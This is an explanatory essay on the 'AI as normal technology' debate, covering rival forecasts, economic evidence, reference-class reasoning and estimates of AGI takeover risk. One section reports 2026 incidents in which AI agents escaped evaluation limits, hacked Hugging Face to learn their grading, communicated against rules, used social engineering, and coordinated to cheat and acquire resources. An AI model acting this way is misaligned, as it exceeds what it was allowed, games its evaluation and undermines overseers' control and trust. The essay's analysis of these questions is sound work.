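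### Six objections from the AI Futures Project

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's claims. It was written by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superhuman. The project's members expect AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and think this would make most of the limits the essay describes irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor declined to reply point by point because they thought the response mostly didn't address their actual position, but the guide answers several of its arguments.

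The dispute begins with how quickly people adopt AI. The AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users set the pace, while the essay focuses on the most cautious. A hospital may take years to approve a diagnostic tool, but its doctors can open a chatbot today. One study found that 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and another found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures include trivial uses as well as serious ones. The American Medical Association counted the transcription of dictated notes when it reported that most doctors used AI. Only about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

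Those figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of how deeply AI had spread by then. But the AI Futures Project's scenario depends mainly on use by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies use their own latest models almost immediately, and slow adoption in hospitals would not hold them back.

The AI Futures Project argues that self-driving cars took decades because AI needs a lot of data, and that future systems may need much less, since teenagers learn to drive in a few months. A commenter objects that human learners may draw on abilities built in by evolution, so their speed is weak evidence of how fast a machine could learn. The AI Futures Project agrees with the essay that AI's role in research will grow gradually, but adds that gradual growth can still be dangerously steep. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because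 the main obstacles lie outside the AI. For example, a system can rewrite its own code, but it still has to wait for the results of a clinical trial. The AI Futures Project thinks superintelligence could help remove such obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to reduce bureaucracy, so the strength of this reply depends on how capable AI could become.

The third objection addresses this point. The AI Futures Project cites a humorous paper that uses the usual arguments against superintelligence to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. Size has several dimensions, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. The Project also sees no reason why today's best forecasters should be near the limit of what is possible, since new methods have beaten earlier experts before. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never tied human ability to biology. They say that better data, training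 and tools, including AI, improve human forecasting.

This answer clears up a misunderstanding, but the comparison is open to another criticism. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls the comparison true "by construction", because any improvement in AI also improves the human-AI team. In chess, such teams beat computers for a time, but by about 2013 the human partner had become useless. AI also raised accuracy from about 40 to about 90 percent in protein structure prediction, a task in which speed had not limited people. A better test is whether the human partner still adds anything. Where the human adds nothing, people can no longer check the AI's work by understanding it better than the AI does, and must rely on other safeguards.

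The fourth objection is that control won't be enough without alignment. A strong password protects someone from an ordinary thief but not from Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Intelligence agencies therefore use good computer security and check that their employees are loyal. The AI Futures Project accepts control as a way to gain time while AI is close to human level, but expects control to fail later. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that control without alignment didn't "even seem particularly hard". They qualified that judgment a year later.

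The two sides also disagree about how to treat uncertain risks. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could reveal whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that seemed to have a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements settled the question. They say nuclear war is different because further observation is unlikely to remove the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project replies that the outcome of a nuclear crisis may also depend on unknown facts, such as a leader's plans, and that forecasters disagree widely about that risk too. It adds that even if the distinction were valid, it would not justify waiting, and gives the example of early March 2020, when some people played down Covid-19 because the warnings depended on unproven assumptions.

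The guide doesn't respond to this objection, but the AI Futures Project overstates the essay's position when it takes "speculative" to mean that policymakers should ignore the risk. The essay makes reducing uncertainty a major goal of policy, and its asteroid example also supports taking such risks seriously, since astronomers kept measuring until they had an answer.

The AI Futures Project's last objection is about timing. It guesses from the essay's comparison with the Industrial Revolution that Narayanan and Kapoor expect 50 to 100 years to pass before anything more extreme than the world they describe. Even then, it argues, some preparation should start now, since people today regret that earlier generations did so little about climate change and antibiotic resistance. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that detailed scenarios for 2035 or 2045 make sense only within the superintelligence view.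 Their refusal to invent dates is reasonable, but it gives governments no basis for deciding when to begin work that takes decades. The two sides still agree on many measures, including transparency rules and whistleblower protection, and the AI Futures Project calls its opponents about 75 percent allies.

### What the economy shows so far

By late 2026, companies were spending heavily on AI. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports a projection of $10.3 trillion in spending between 2025 and 2032, which would be larger relative to the US economy than the railroad, highway or telecommunications booms. Spending on this scale could look like evidence that AI is already transforming the economy.

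In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) found a much smaller effect. He used the Federal Reserve's large economic model to estimate what would have happened without the data centre boom. He estimated that the construction had raised US GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the equipment came from abroad. Together with the accompanying rise in share prices, it had raised GDP by about 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. These effects come from people spending money, and would occur even if the AI were useless. Furman also believes AI has begun to make workers more productive, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large".

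Federal Reserve staff reached similar conclusions about work. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI use was growing rapidly, but that most firms used it lightly or not at all. Its effects on the labour market were small and mixed. Productivity growth had recently picked up, but probably for reasons that predated the spread of generative AI.

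These findings fit the prediction of slow diffusion and count against predictions of mass unemployment by 2026. They are weaker evidence against the superintelligence view, because the AI Futures Project expects AI companies to use AI to build better AI before most of the economy changes. Both sides would therefore predict roughly the small effects seen in 2026. The economic figures are good evidence about how quickly ordinary businesses are changing, but they provide little evidence about what happens inside a few laboratories.

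Software engineering is a more demanding test, because AI has spread further there. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan recalls that many people expected that once AI could write nearly all the code, programmers would become obsolete and software output would increase dramatically. AI now writes nearly all the code on many teams, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster, with unclear benefits for users. Narayanan expects the same in other kinds of office work, even when AI can do every task that someone can clearly specify. People would still decide what needs doing, judge the results and handle work that the specified tasks don't cover.

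The software evidence supports his claim that automating tasks differs from automating a whole job. But it covers only about a year, and the work that falls between tasks may shrink as AI improves. If that work disappeared, software engineering would become a precedent for the opposite conclusion, that automating a job's tasks does automate the job.

### When AI agents acted outside their limits

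The safety half of the argument faced a harder test in 2026, when AI agents took actions that nobody had specifically authorised. In the most prominent case, hundreds of OpenAI's agents reached the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) also describes OpenAI agents that communicated with each other against the rules and others that attacked a public software repository. An agent based on Anthropic's model Claude used social engineering (manipulating people) during a cybersecurity test, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

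Many AI safety researchers considered these events a failure of alignment that would grow worse as agents became more capable and better at hiding their reasoning, while many security specialists blamed companies for neglecting basic precautions. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien describe agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. They also stress how long the public remained unaware. Agents began to escape their limits in May, OpenAI disclosed the problem at the end of July, and the public learned only in August that it was much worse than the company had first implied.

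Kapoor and Narayanan fall between these groups. They think known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and that OpenAI was therefore at fault for not using them. But they add that control is not a solved problem and will keep up with more capable agents only if companies and governments invest in it. They would still prioritize control over alignment for additional funding, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

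The incidents led them to revise their original view in three ways. They had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and evaluate AI, before releasing it widely. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, and so underestimated how fast it could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity.

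The revisions affect the argument's basic assumptions. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had written that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, so society would have many opportunities to intervene between an invention and its effects. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an evaluation, so no customer could have prevented the attack by declining to adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor had also expected markets to penalize poorly controlled AI, but one of the leading companies failed to take basic precautions before the attack despite market pressure. The incident weakens the assumption that a dangerous system would have to get past a series of cautious institutions before it could do much harm.

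Kapoor and Narayanan say that much of the framework survived, including their continuity hypothesis, which holds that dangerous behaviour will appear in mild and visible forms before it can cause a catastrophe, giving people time to respond. They point out that when the agents' behaviour became public, the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. The reaction was also fierce. Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for slower progress in AI capabilities, and that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the call.

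The incidents are real evidence for the hypothesis, because the first escape could have been catastrophic and was not. However, the record includes only the incidents people discovered, so observers would see only clumsy failures even if other agents had hidden their misbehaviour well. The hypothesis would have stronger support if independent investigators searched thoroughly for hidden misbehaviour and found little. It also predicts only that warnings will come, not that anyone will act on them.

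### The condition about self-improvement

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk at a leading machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) said that the ordinary-technology framework is correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one that recursive self-improvement might bring. He also argued that no single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

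This is more cautious than the earlier statements. The original essay said its argument about economic effects would survive any acceleration in AI methods. A few months later, the guide applied the whole framework even to self-improving AI, but it acknowledged in a footnote that the thesis was more likely to be wrong if self-improvement occurred. By September 2026, Narayanan was saying that people could lose their ability to control AI at the stage of "full" self-improvement, a closed process without enough points for human oversight. He suggested this stage as a target for regulation, though he still doubts that it would lead to superintelligence.

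The condition has not been met, but some of the evidence is moving in that direction. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied progress at Anthropic at the company's request. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI's help with writing code, with "substantial uncertainty". Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic withheld the most useful evidence from publication.

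Narayanan warns against treating such figures as proof that an intelligence explosion has begun. AI might complete individual tasks without running the whole research process, and a company might produce more research without making faster progress. He points out that individual scientists have become more productive while, by most measures, science as a whole has slowed. METR's estimate addresses part of this objection because it concerns the models' actual improvement. It doesn't show that each gain is producing a larger one or that people have stopped directing the work, which are the developments that would make the exception apply.

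### Could the revised view still be wrong?

Some critics think the normal-technology view now claims too little to be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in the guide that many readers find the thesis "almost tautological", and they called it a very weak claim themselves. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, says the phrase "can contain multitudes". Narayanan and Kapoor's essay allows for systems that come close to matching human intelligence, and *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks why anyone would call such systems "normal".

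Audrey Watters, a critic of educational technology, objects from the opposite direction. She argues in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026) that the word "normal" makes AI seem like the next step in inevitable progress and hides the interests behind it. Some people may hear the phrase that way, but Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly reject the idea that technology determines its own future.

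No observation could show that AI isn't "normal" if the word only means that people and institutions influence its effects. The more specific claims could still fail. Observations like these would count heavily against them:

1. Productivity rises sharply across the economy within a few years, while organisations and laws remain much as they were.
2. AI takes over nearly all the specifiable tasks in an occupation, and the human jobs then disappear.
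3. AI gains a clear and lasting lead over expert teams in political forecasting, or over skilled people in persuading others to act against their own interests.
4. An AI system causes serious harm of a kind that no smaller incident had foreshadowed.
5. Agents repeatedly defeat good control methods that a company has applied properly.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* claims that events are already refuting the third prediction. On forecasting, it cites Forecasting Research Institute findings that AI had overtaken the typical member of the public but still trailed the best human forecasters by about 20 percent. The institute projected a tie by mid-2027, but it would take a consistent AI lead to refute the prediction. On persuasion, the paper cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than humans in debates. But people lose nothing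 by changing their minds in a debate, so the study doesn't test whether AI can persuade them to harm their own interests.

The exception for self-improvement is a more serious problem for the framework than the word "normal". If AI began to improve itself and transformed the world within a few years, supporters could say that the framework no longer applied but had been right until then. Its claims about the earlier period would still be testable. But the framework can't be used to judge how likely the exception is, which is what people most need to know when they estimate the risk of catastrophe. The history of electricity is little help in judging this, because electricity didn't take over the engineering work needed to improve it.

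In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) defends a position between the two camps. He sympathises with sceptics who acknowledge how fast AI is advancing but doubt that superintelligence is imminent, and he gives weight to the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. But he also points to the length of software tasks that AI can complete, which has doubled every three to four months since 2024, and to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician at Anthropic found with Claude in November 2026. He thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that the superintelligence view is wrong about speed and scale. Self-improvement may be slower, AI's abilities less even and social change more gradual than that view predicts, but AI would still be developing in the same direction.

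Williams is right that a slow approach to very capable AI would not remove the problem of alignment. But speed is only part of Narayanan and Kapoor's disagreement with the superintelligence view. They also argue that AI systems need not gain power as they become more capable, because people can keep limiting what the systems are able to do. If control keeps pace with capabilities, a slower path could lead to a quite different outcome. Otherwise, slow diffusion only gives people more time to find a solution.

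## Choosing which past cases to compare AI with

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity, while other writers compare it with nuclear weapons, a new species or a failed prophecy. Each comparison has some basis in fact, but they lead to very different expectations. Before forecasters can estimate a rate from history, they have to choose which past cases to count, and they can't make that choice from the data alone.

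### The reference class problem

Philosophers often illustrate the reference class problem with gatecrashers at a rodeo. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, discuss a version in which 99 percent of the crowd got in without paying, but only 10 percent of the former Boy Scouts and 33 percent of the Canadians did. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout there. The chance that he didn't pay is 99, 10 or 33 percent, depending on which group he is counted in.

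All three figures are accurate, so more careful counting won't help. Someone might try to combine them. The odds that a random member of the crowd failed to pay are 99 to 1. Learning that the person is a former scout changes the odds to 1 to 9, which divides them by 891. Learning instead that the person is Canadian changes them to 1 to 2, which divides them by 198. If the two facts were independent, both among those who paid and among those who didn't, the odds for Alfred would be

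99 ÷ (891 × 198) = 1/1,782

That is a chance of about 0.06 percent, far below any of the original figures. But Canadian scouts might behave quite differently from other scouts and other Canadians, and nobody has data on them apart from Alfred.

The logician John Venn described the general difficulty in *The Logic of Chance*, a nineteenth-century book on probability. He wrote that any person or event has countless properties, and so might be considered as "belonging to an indefinite number of different classes of things". For example, he asked how likely John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, was to live to sixty-one. Englishmen, fifty-year-olds and tuberculosis patients die at different rates, and Smith belongs to all three groups.

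The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach named the problem. In *The Theory of Probability* (1949), he proposed using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. But narrower classes contain fewer cases. If a car insurer finds that 10 percent of 1,000 drivers have had an accident, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points. With only ten drivers, it is nearly 20 points. There may also be no single narrowest class. At the rodeo, the scouts and the Canadians overlap in only one person, and neither group contains the other.

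Courts have faced the same difficulty. In 1991, officers at a New York airport caught Charles Shonubi smuggling heroin. His sentence depended partly on how much he had carried on seven earlier trips, which nobody had measured. Prosecutors offered data on the amounts carried by other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport during the same period. The data couldn't show that nationality and airport were the right features for choosing which smugglers to compare him with.

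Reichenbach's rule is even less help with advanced AI. The narrowest class is advanced AI itself, which has no finished cases. A forecaster has to widen the class until it includes some, but the rule doesn't determine whether to add other machines, other intelligent beings or other things that people have feared.

It might seem that only people who define probability as a frequency have this problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other main interpretations of probability meet it as well:

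- People who count equally possible outcomes have to decide how to divide up the possibilities.
- People who think probability measures the support that evidence gives to a claim have to decide which evidence to include.
- People who think it is a physical tendency have to say what has the tendency, for example scouts at rodeos or this particular man on this particular day.
- People who treat it as a degree of belief can avoid the problem by accepting any consistent set of beliefs, but then the number gives nobody else a reason to act on it. If they require beliefs to match known frequencies, they have to choose which frequencies.

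Hájek concludes that the versions that escape the problem do so by giving no guidance. He suggests treating every probability as conditional, for example as the chance that Alfred failed to pay given that he was a scout. This removes the contradiction, because the three figures are then answers to three different questions. But it doesn't settle which answer the rodeo's owner should use when deciding whether to accuse Alfred.

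*Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, a 2023 reply to the philosopher Fuller, likewise argues that calling probabilities degrees of belief doesn't answer the main question of which objective considerations should constrain them. A researcher who describes their 10 percent estimate of existential catastrophe as a personal belief therefore still needs to explain which facts it is based on.

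The problem is easier when many predictions can be checked. Suppose a hospital has two statistical models that predict which patients will need to return. For a large group of patients, one model gives an average chance of 10 percent and the other 30 percent. Roth and Tolbert would treat those patients as a new reference class and count how many return. If 28 percent do, the hospital can correct the first model for that group and look for the next group on which the models disagree. They calculate that if both models are reasonably good to begin with, about 34,000 records would be enough to bring them within 5 percentage points of each other for 95 percent of patients.

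The method can't settle a prediction about a single case, as Roth and Tolbert stress, so it can't settle whether advanced AI will cause an existential catastrophe. It could help with questions such as how often coding agents ignore a restriction, because companies can observe thousands of cases.

### Six classes for advanced AI

The rodeo figures all concern one outcome, whether someone paid. The classes that people have proposed for advanced AI often concern different outcomes.

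| Reference class | Past members | What a forecaster would expect from AI |
|---|---|---|
| **General-purpose technologies** | Steam power, electricity, the internet | Large effects over decades, with harms that institutions learn to manage |
| **Dangerous inventions** | Nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens | Accidents and near misses, but survival so far |
| **More capable species displacing others** | Humans and the other great apes | The less capable side loses control of its future |
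| **Corporations and states** | Trading companies, modern governments | Powerful agents that laws restrain imperfectly |
| **Failed predictions of doom** | Religious and secular prophecies | The feared event doesn't happen |
| **Major shifts in economic growth** | The starts of farming and industry | Much faster growth, with gains that spread beyond the first movers |

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with general-purpose technologies, but only to predict the pace of AI's effects. Comparisons with dangerous inventions are common in work on treaties and inspections, such as the nuclear literature that Hatz reviewed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the comparison with species in *Human Compatible* (2019). He calls the difficulty of keeping power over machines more intelligent than humans the gorilla problem, because gorillas now depend on human decisions for their survival. The political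 theorist David Runciman, in *The Handover* (2023), treats states and corporations as artificial agents that people created long before AI.

Much of the disagreement is already present in these choices. Someone who groups AI with electricity has assumed it will remain a tool, while someone who groups it with species has assumed it will pursue its own ends. Corporations fall somewhere in between, because they can pursue goals that none of their employees share but need people to carry them out.

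The class of failed predictions is unusual because it consists of beliefs. Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, responds to a LessWrong user called taw, who wanted to dismiss the idea of an explosion in machine intelligence. Taw grouped the idea with beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and said that such beliefs had come true 0 percent of the time. That figure depends on which beliefs taw includes. It may hold for religious prophecies, but not if the class includes physicists' warnings in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible.

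A long run of false alarms is still a good reason to doubt the next one. But it is evidence about the people who raise alarms, so it counts for less if their reasons have changed. A warning based on experiments on AI systems deserves different consideration from one based on scripture.

### Hanson's growth transitions and Yudkowsky's reply

In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), the economist Robin Hanson looks for a reference class for advanced AI by dividing human history into three eras of roughly steady growth.

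| Era | Approximate doubling time | Speed compared with the era before |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunting and gathering** | 250,000 years | Not applicable |
| **Farming** | 900 years | About 250 times as fast |
| **Industry** | 15 years | About 60 times as fast |

If another transition followed the same pattern, growth would again become 60 to 250 times as fast. Hanson says the world economy would then double every week to every month, but dividing the 15-year doubling time by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks to three months. He thought the most likely cause would be machines that could do most human mental work, because about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes to wages. An invention that improved only manufacturing or energy would affect too small a part of the economy.

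Hanson used the same transitions to predict who would benefit. In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), he argues that people have become better at sharing information and more dependent on one another, so those who start a transition displace others less than they used to. Britain began the Industrial Revolution but didn't gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe. He therefore expected the next transition to bring only moderate inequality, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world". A misaligned AI with many equally capable rivals would be less likely to take control than one far ahead of everyone else.

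The evidence is thin, as Hanson acknowledges. He has two fairly clear transitions, and perhaps two earlier ones that he calls very speculative. He also measures growth differently across eras, using population for the oldest human era and economic output for the most recent. The forecast depends on which past eras he uses for comparison. Hanson counts nine doublings in the hunting era, seven in the farming era and ten so far in the industrial era, which would make the next transition overdue. If he instead uses the 16 doublings of animal brain size before humans appeared, the next transition comes around 2075. He still thinks it would be foolish to ignore the pattern.

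Yudkowsky answered with a parable, *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), in which Plato argues that souls must survive in Hades because death resembles sleep. Another character objects that Kahneman's cases were almost as alike as flips of the same coin, while Plato is generalising between processes with different internal mechanisms. According to MinibearRex's (2012) summary, Yudkowsky argues in another post, *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, that two things that look alike may work differently, so studying one is usually a poor way to predict the other.

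Hanson replied in *Parsing The Parable* that he had never called his outside view the only or best one. He thought inside and outside views were typically about equally valuable.

Yudkowsky's objection is clearest in the case of Moore's law, the regular doubling of components on a computer chip. In *The Weak Inside View* (2008), he accepts that it was reasonable in 2008 to extend the trend to 2015. But human engineers had produced that trend. He argues that if minds that thought a million times faster took over their work, progress should speed up, and that the earlier trend could not be used to show otherwise.

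Yudkowsky was willing to predict only the direction of the change, and said he could not derive a doubling time from his theory or give a date for self-improving AI. One commenter complained that a prediction without a date can never be proved wrong. Another said that computers already helped to design chips, and that each generation needed more of this help just to keep up the old pace. This commenter added that people who followed the graph had done well, while those who expected a departure from it had done badly. Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't know how to resolve the disagreement, and that he couldn't think of a historical case in which the two methods had given conflicting predictions and one had proved better.

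Hanson was less committed to his series than the dispute might suggest. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if it stopped, Hanson put the chance that it would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half. Their exchange grew into a longer debate, which they later collected in a book. The book opens with a post by Hanson about companies whose tools help improve one another, an older and more ordinary form of self-improvement.

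Hanson has used other classes too. In a conversation recorded by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2016), he proposed ordinary software development as the benchmark for AI, unless there were specific reasons to expect AI to differ. A software insight rarely gives its owner an advantage across the whole economy. The research group AI Impacts reports that he also compared an earlier stage of the present AI boom with previous booms and thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. He used each class for a different question: how fast growth could become, who would gain and when AI would arrive. It is reasonable to use different classes for different questions, but anyone who does so should explain why.

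Yudkowsky is right that two or three transitions can't establish how fast the next economy will grow, but his own method can't either. He and Hanson both expected advanced AI to make progress much faster, and they disagreed mainly about whether one project could get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson's argument on that question also depends on why past innovators lost their lead, which was that others could copy them and that they needed trading partners. If an AI developer could keep its methods secret and its systems could do without outside help, the trend toward smaller advantages would give little protection against one project getting far ahead.

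### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky had made a more general complaint in 2005, in a mailing-list message called *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*. A real outside view, he wrote, is available when someone can open a statistical paper or ask an expert what happened the last dozen times people tried something similar. Without such a record, people have to gather cases from memory, and those who expect a new technology to succeed may remember successful predictions while sceptics remember failures.

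By 2010 Yudkowsky was calling the argument over which past cases to compare AI with "reference class tennis". Taw compared self-improving AI with failed prophecies, and Hanson compared it with farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose, he would compare it with the origin of life and the arrival of human design, both of which changed what kinds of things could exist. He would conclude from those cases that anyone who expects the future to resemble the past will look far too conservative.

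People can argue indefinitely over which class of past cases AI belongs to, because it shares something with every class they name. Events may not settle the argument either. If one AI system rapidly outgrew all others, people could say afterwards that it had been like the origin of life. If the whole economy accelerated, they could compare it to the start of farming, and if nothing happened, to a failed prophecy. Each comparison would fit the outcome, but nobody could have known in advance which to use.

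Yudkowsky also thought that people used the phrase "outside view" to end discussions. He contrasted this with a case where ending the discussion is reasonable. Suppose a student plans to finish an essay eight days before the deadline. The student planned to finish the last three essays nine or ten days early, but finished them only one or two days early. Studies of many other students show the same pattern and also that planning in more detail makes people more optimistic. A forecaster can then predict that the essay will be about one day early and ignore the student's reasons for expecting better. Yudkowsky argued that Hanson had no comparable evidence for ignoring arguments about how self-improving AI would work, and that the studies of students could not provide it.

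Hanson protested in the comments that he had spent years engaging with such arguments and had never tried to stop them. Yudkowsky accepted that Hanson usually didn't try to stop them, but maintained that one of his 2008 posts had. In that post, Hanson wrote that people overuse the inside view partly because they want to show off their knowledge. That may be true of some people, but it doesn't answer their arguments.

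Hanson also said in the exchange that outside and inside views lie on a continuum. Outside views rely on surface-level categories that have proved useful many times, while inside views rely on more theoretical categories and longer chains of inference. He wanted Yudkowsky to examine how well ideas such as "intelligence" and "self-improving" had served earlier forecasters. Yudkowsky wanted both sides to list, without labels, the events they were using as evidence.

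Yudkowsky's test of removing a class's label weakens both Hanson's case and his own. Without the label, Hanson's evidence is that farmers multiplied faster than hunters and that factories later increased output faster still. It is hard to infer from this how self-improving software would behave. Yudkowsky's alternative class is no better, since it consists of molecules that began to copy themselves and apes that began to design tools. He offered it only to show how people choose such classes, and said he would rather reason from causes.

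### Many methods under one name

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, thought the whole vocabulary had become misleading. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, lists practices that he had heard people call the outside view:

- counting how often similar events happened in similar situations
- extending a trend
- averaging the results of several methods
- correcting for a suspected bias
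- deferring to a large group, such as surveyed experts or financial markets
- doubting an idea because it sounds like science fiction
- starting from a low probability, whether or not any data support it

His list for the inside view is equally mixed, and includes detailed causal models, expert knowledge, vivid imagination and deference to a few trusted people. One researcher's model of when advanced AI would arrive appears on both lists. Extending a trend can also count as either view, depending on whether the forecaster gives a reason for choosing that trend.

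Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20 percent of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class. He accepts that every method on his lists is sometimes appropriate, but he objects that people give all of them the credit that reference class forecasting has earned. Flyvbjerg's record with road budgets, for example, is no evidence that strange-sounding ideas are false. It also doesn't support someone who decides that AI researchers are biased toward early dates and adds ten years to their estimate. Flyvbjerg took the size of his correction from past projects, while this person chose it by intuition and may have ignored biases in the other direction.

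Kokotajlo says forecasting research also doesn't support the common habit of making one estimate by "outside" methods and another by "inside" methods, then weighting them by feel. He recommends dropping both terms and naming the method used, so a listener knows whether to ask for a dataset, a trend line or a list of experts.

Two later reviewers of his post thought this went too far. One had found the distinction useful for years and argued that misuse is a poor reason to abandon a word, since people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism". The other thought the methods within each list had more in common than Kokotajlo allowed, because the outside methods look at patterns and the inside methods at mechanisms, but agreed that calling a method "outside" doesn't make it scientific. Neither criticism undermines Kokotajlo's main point that each method needs its own evidence that it works, even if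 the methods are related.

### Three remedies and their limits

Medical researchers often register the outcome they will measure before a trial begins, so that they can't later report whichever result looks best. Forecasters could similarly commit to a reference class before finding out how often its members ended badly. This would make it harder to choose a class because its rate is convenient. But most people already know roughly how the familiar classes turned out. They know, for example, that electricity didn't cause human extinction and that gorillas are endangered. Two honest forecasters could also commit to different classes and still disagree as much as before.

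Yudkowsky would require past cases to share causes with the case being predicted. This would exclude many superficial comparisons, and it explains why a student's past essays help predict the next one. With enough data, statistics can help find the relevant features. House valuers can learn from thousands of sales that the number of bathrooms affects the price and the owner's eye colour doesn't. But Hanson has only two clear transitions, which is too few to show which of their many features mattered. To apply the requirement to AI, a forecaster would first need to know what determines whether an advanced system stays under human control, which people hoped the historical record would help them learn. A strict requirement may also exclude every past case.

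AI must be as similar to the members of a class of past cases as they are to one another, and the members must resemble one another closely enough for their outcomes to be informative. A class that contains the origin of life, the printing press and the French Revolution would easily meet the first condition but not the second, because its members have so little in common.

The remaining remedy is to use several classes and report the whole range of results, so readers can see how much the forecast depends on the choice of class. But if someone averages the results into one number, that number depends on how the classes are divided. Suppose three classes suggest risks of 0, 5 and 40 percent, which average 15 percent. If a sceptic splits the class that gave 0 into religious and secular prophecies, the average falls to about 11 percent, though nobody has learned anything new. Weighting the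 classes by relevance would prevent this, but the forecaster would then have to defend the weights. The range also depends on which classes people thought to include, so the actual risk could fall outside it.

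## Calculating a base rate for catastrophe

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) uses several of the classes that people compare AI with to estimate the chance of catastrophe as a percentage. Freitas-Groff knew of no earlier attempt. The estimates are for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people across most kinds of mental work. He calls the exercise rough and non-academic, and wants readers to treat the results as starting points and adjust them.

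Freitas-Groff looked at two outcomes, human extinction and what he calls takeover, which is the share of the resources now available to humans that AI would come to control. Neither is quite the same as existential catastrophe. Extinction leaves out cases where people survive but permanently lose control of their future. AI could also control a great deal and leave people better off, and this would still count as takeover. He expects the risk of existential catastrophe to lie somewhere between the two figures.

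### From reference classes to percentages

The figure for displaced species, for example, depends on many choices. About half the species of megafauna (very large animals, such as mammoths) died out after humans arrived. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused. He therefore divided 50 percent by eight, which gives 6.25 percent for an average great ape species. Dividing instead by the roughly 450 species of primate gives 0.11 percent. He made similar calculations for whole genera and for mammals now under threat, and added the effect of human-introduced mammals on island birds.

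He then adjusted for how fast an AI might act. He gave half the weight to an AI that acts at the pace of an animal species, and so causes almost no extinctions in its first fifty years. He gave the other half to an AI that performs as much computation in that time as humans did over their history. He reports the result as 6.69 percent in his summary but as 8.24 percent on a later page.

Dividing by eight is reasonable if AI resembles a typical clever animal, but if it resembles humans, the cleverest animal, the divisor should be one and the estimate returns to 50 percent. Freitas-Groff recognises this and says the human case might even understate the danger.

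He used simpler methods for most of the other classes. For known extinction threats he took published estimates, such as the yearly chance of an asteroid more than 10 kilometres wide. For AI incidents he fitted statistical curves to recorded deaths and extended them to eight billion, although none of the curves passed a test of fit. These are his results for extinction within fifty years:

| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff measured | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Weighted average |
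|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Displaced species** | Share of species that die out after a more capable one arrives | 0 | 67% | 6.69% |
| **Threatening inventions** | Chance of extinction per invention, given that none has caused it | 0.61% | 6.33% | 3.94% |
| **Product defects** | Share of cars, drugs and meat with a serious or deadly fault | 2 in 10 billion | 58.5% | 2.29% |
| **AI incidents so far** | Chance of eight billion deaths | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
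| **Known extinction threats** | Chance of extinction from asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and others | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |

Freitas-Groff used several reference classes to estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070. He gave the most weight to displaced species and the next most to known threats, because he found the other classes much less informative. His estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined the classes.

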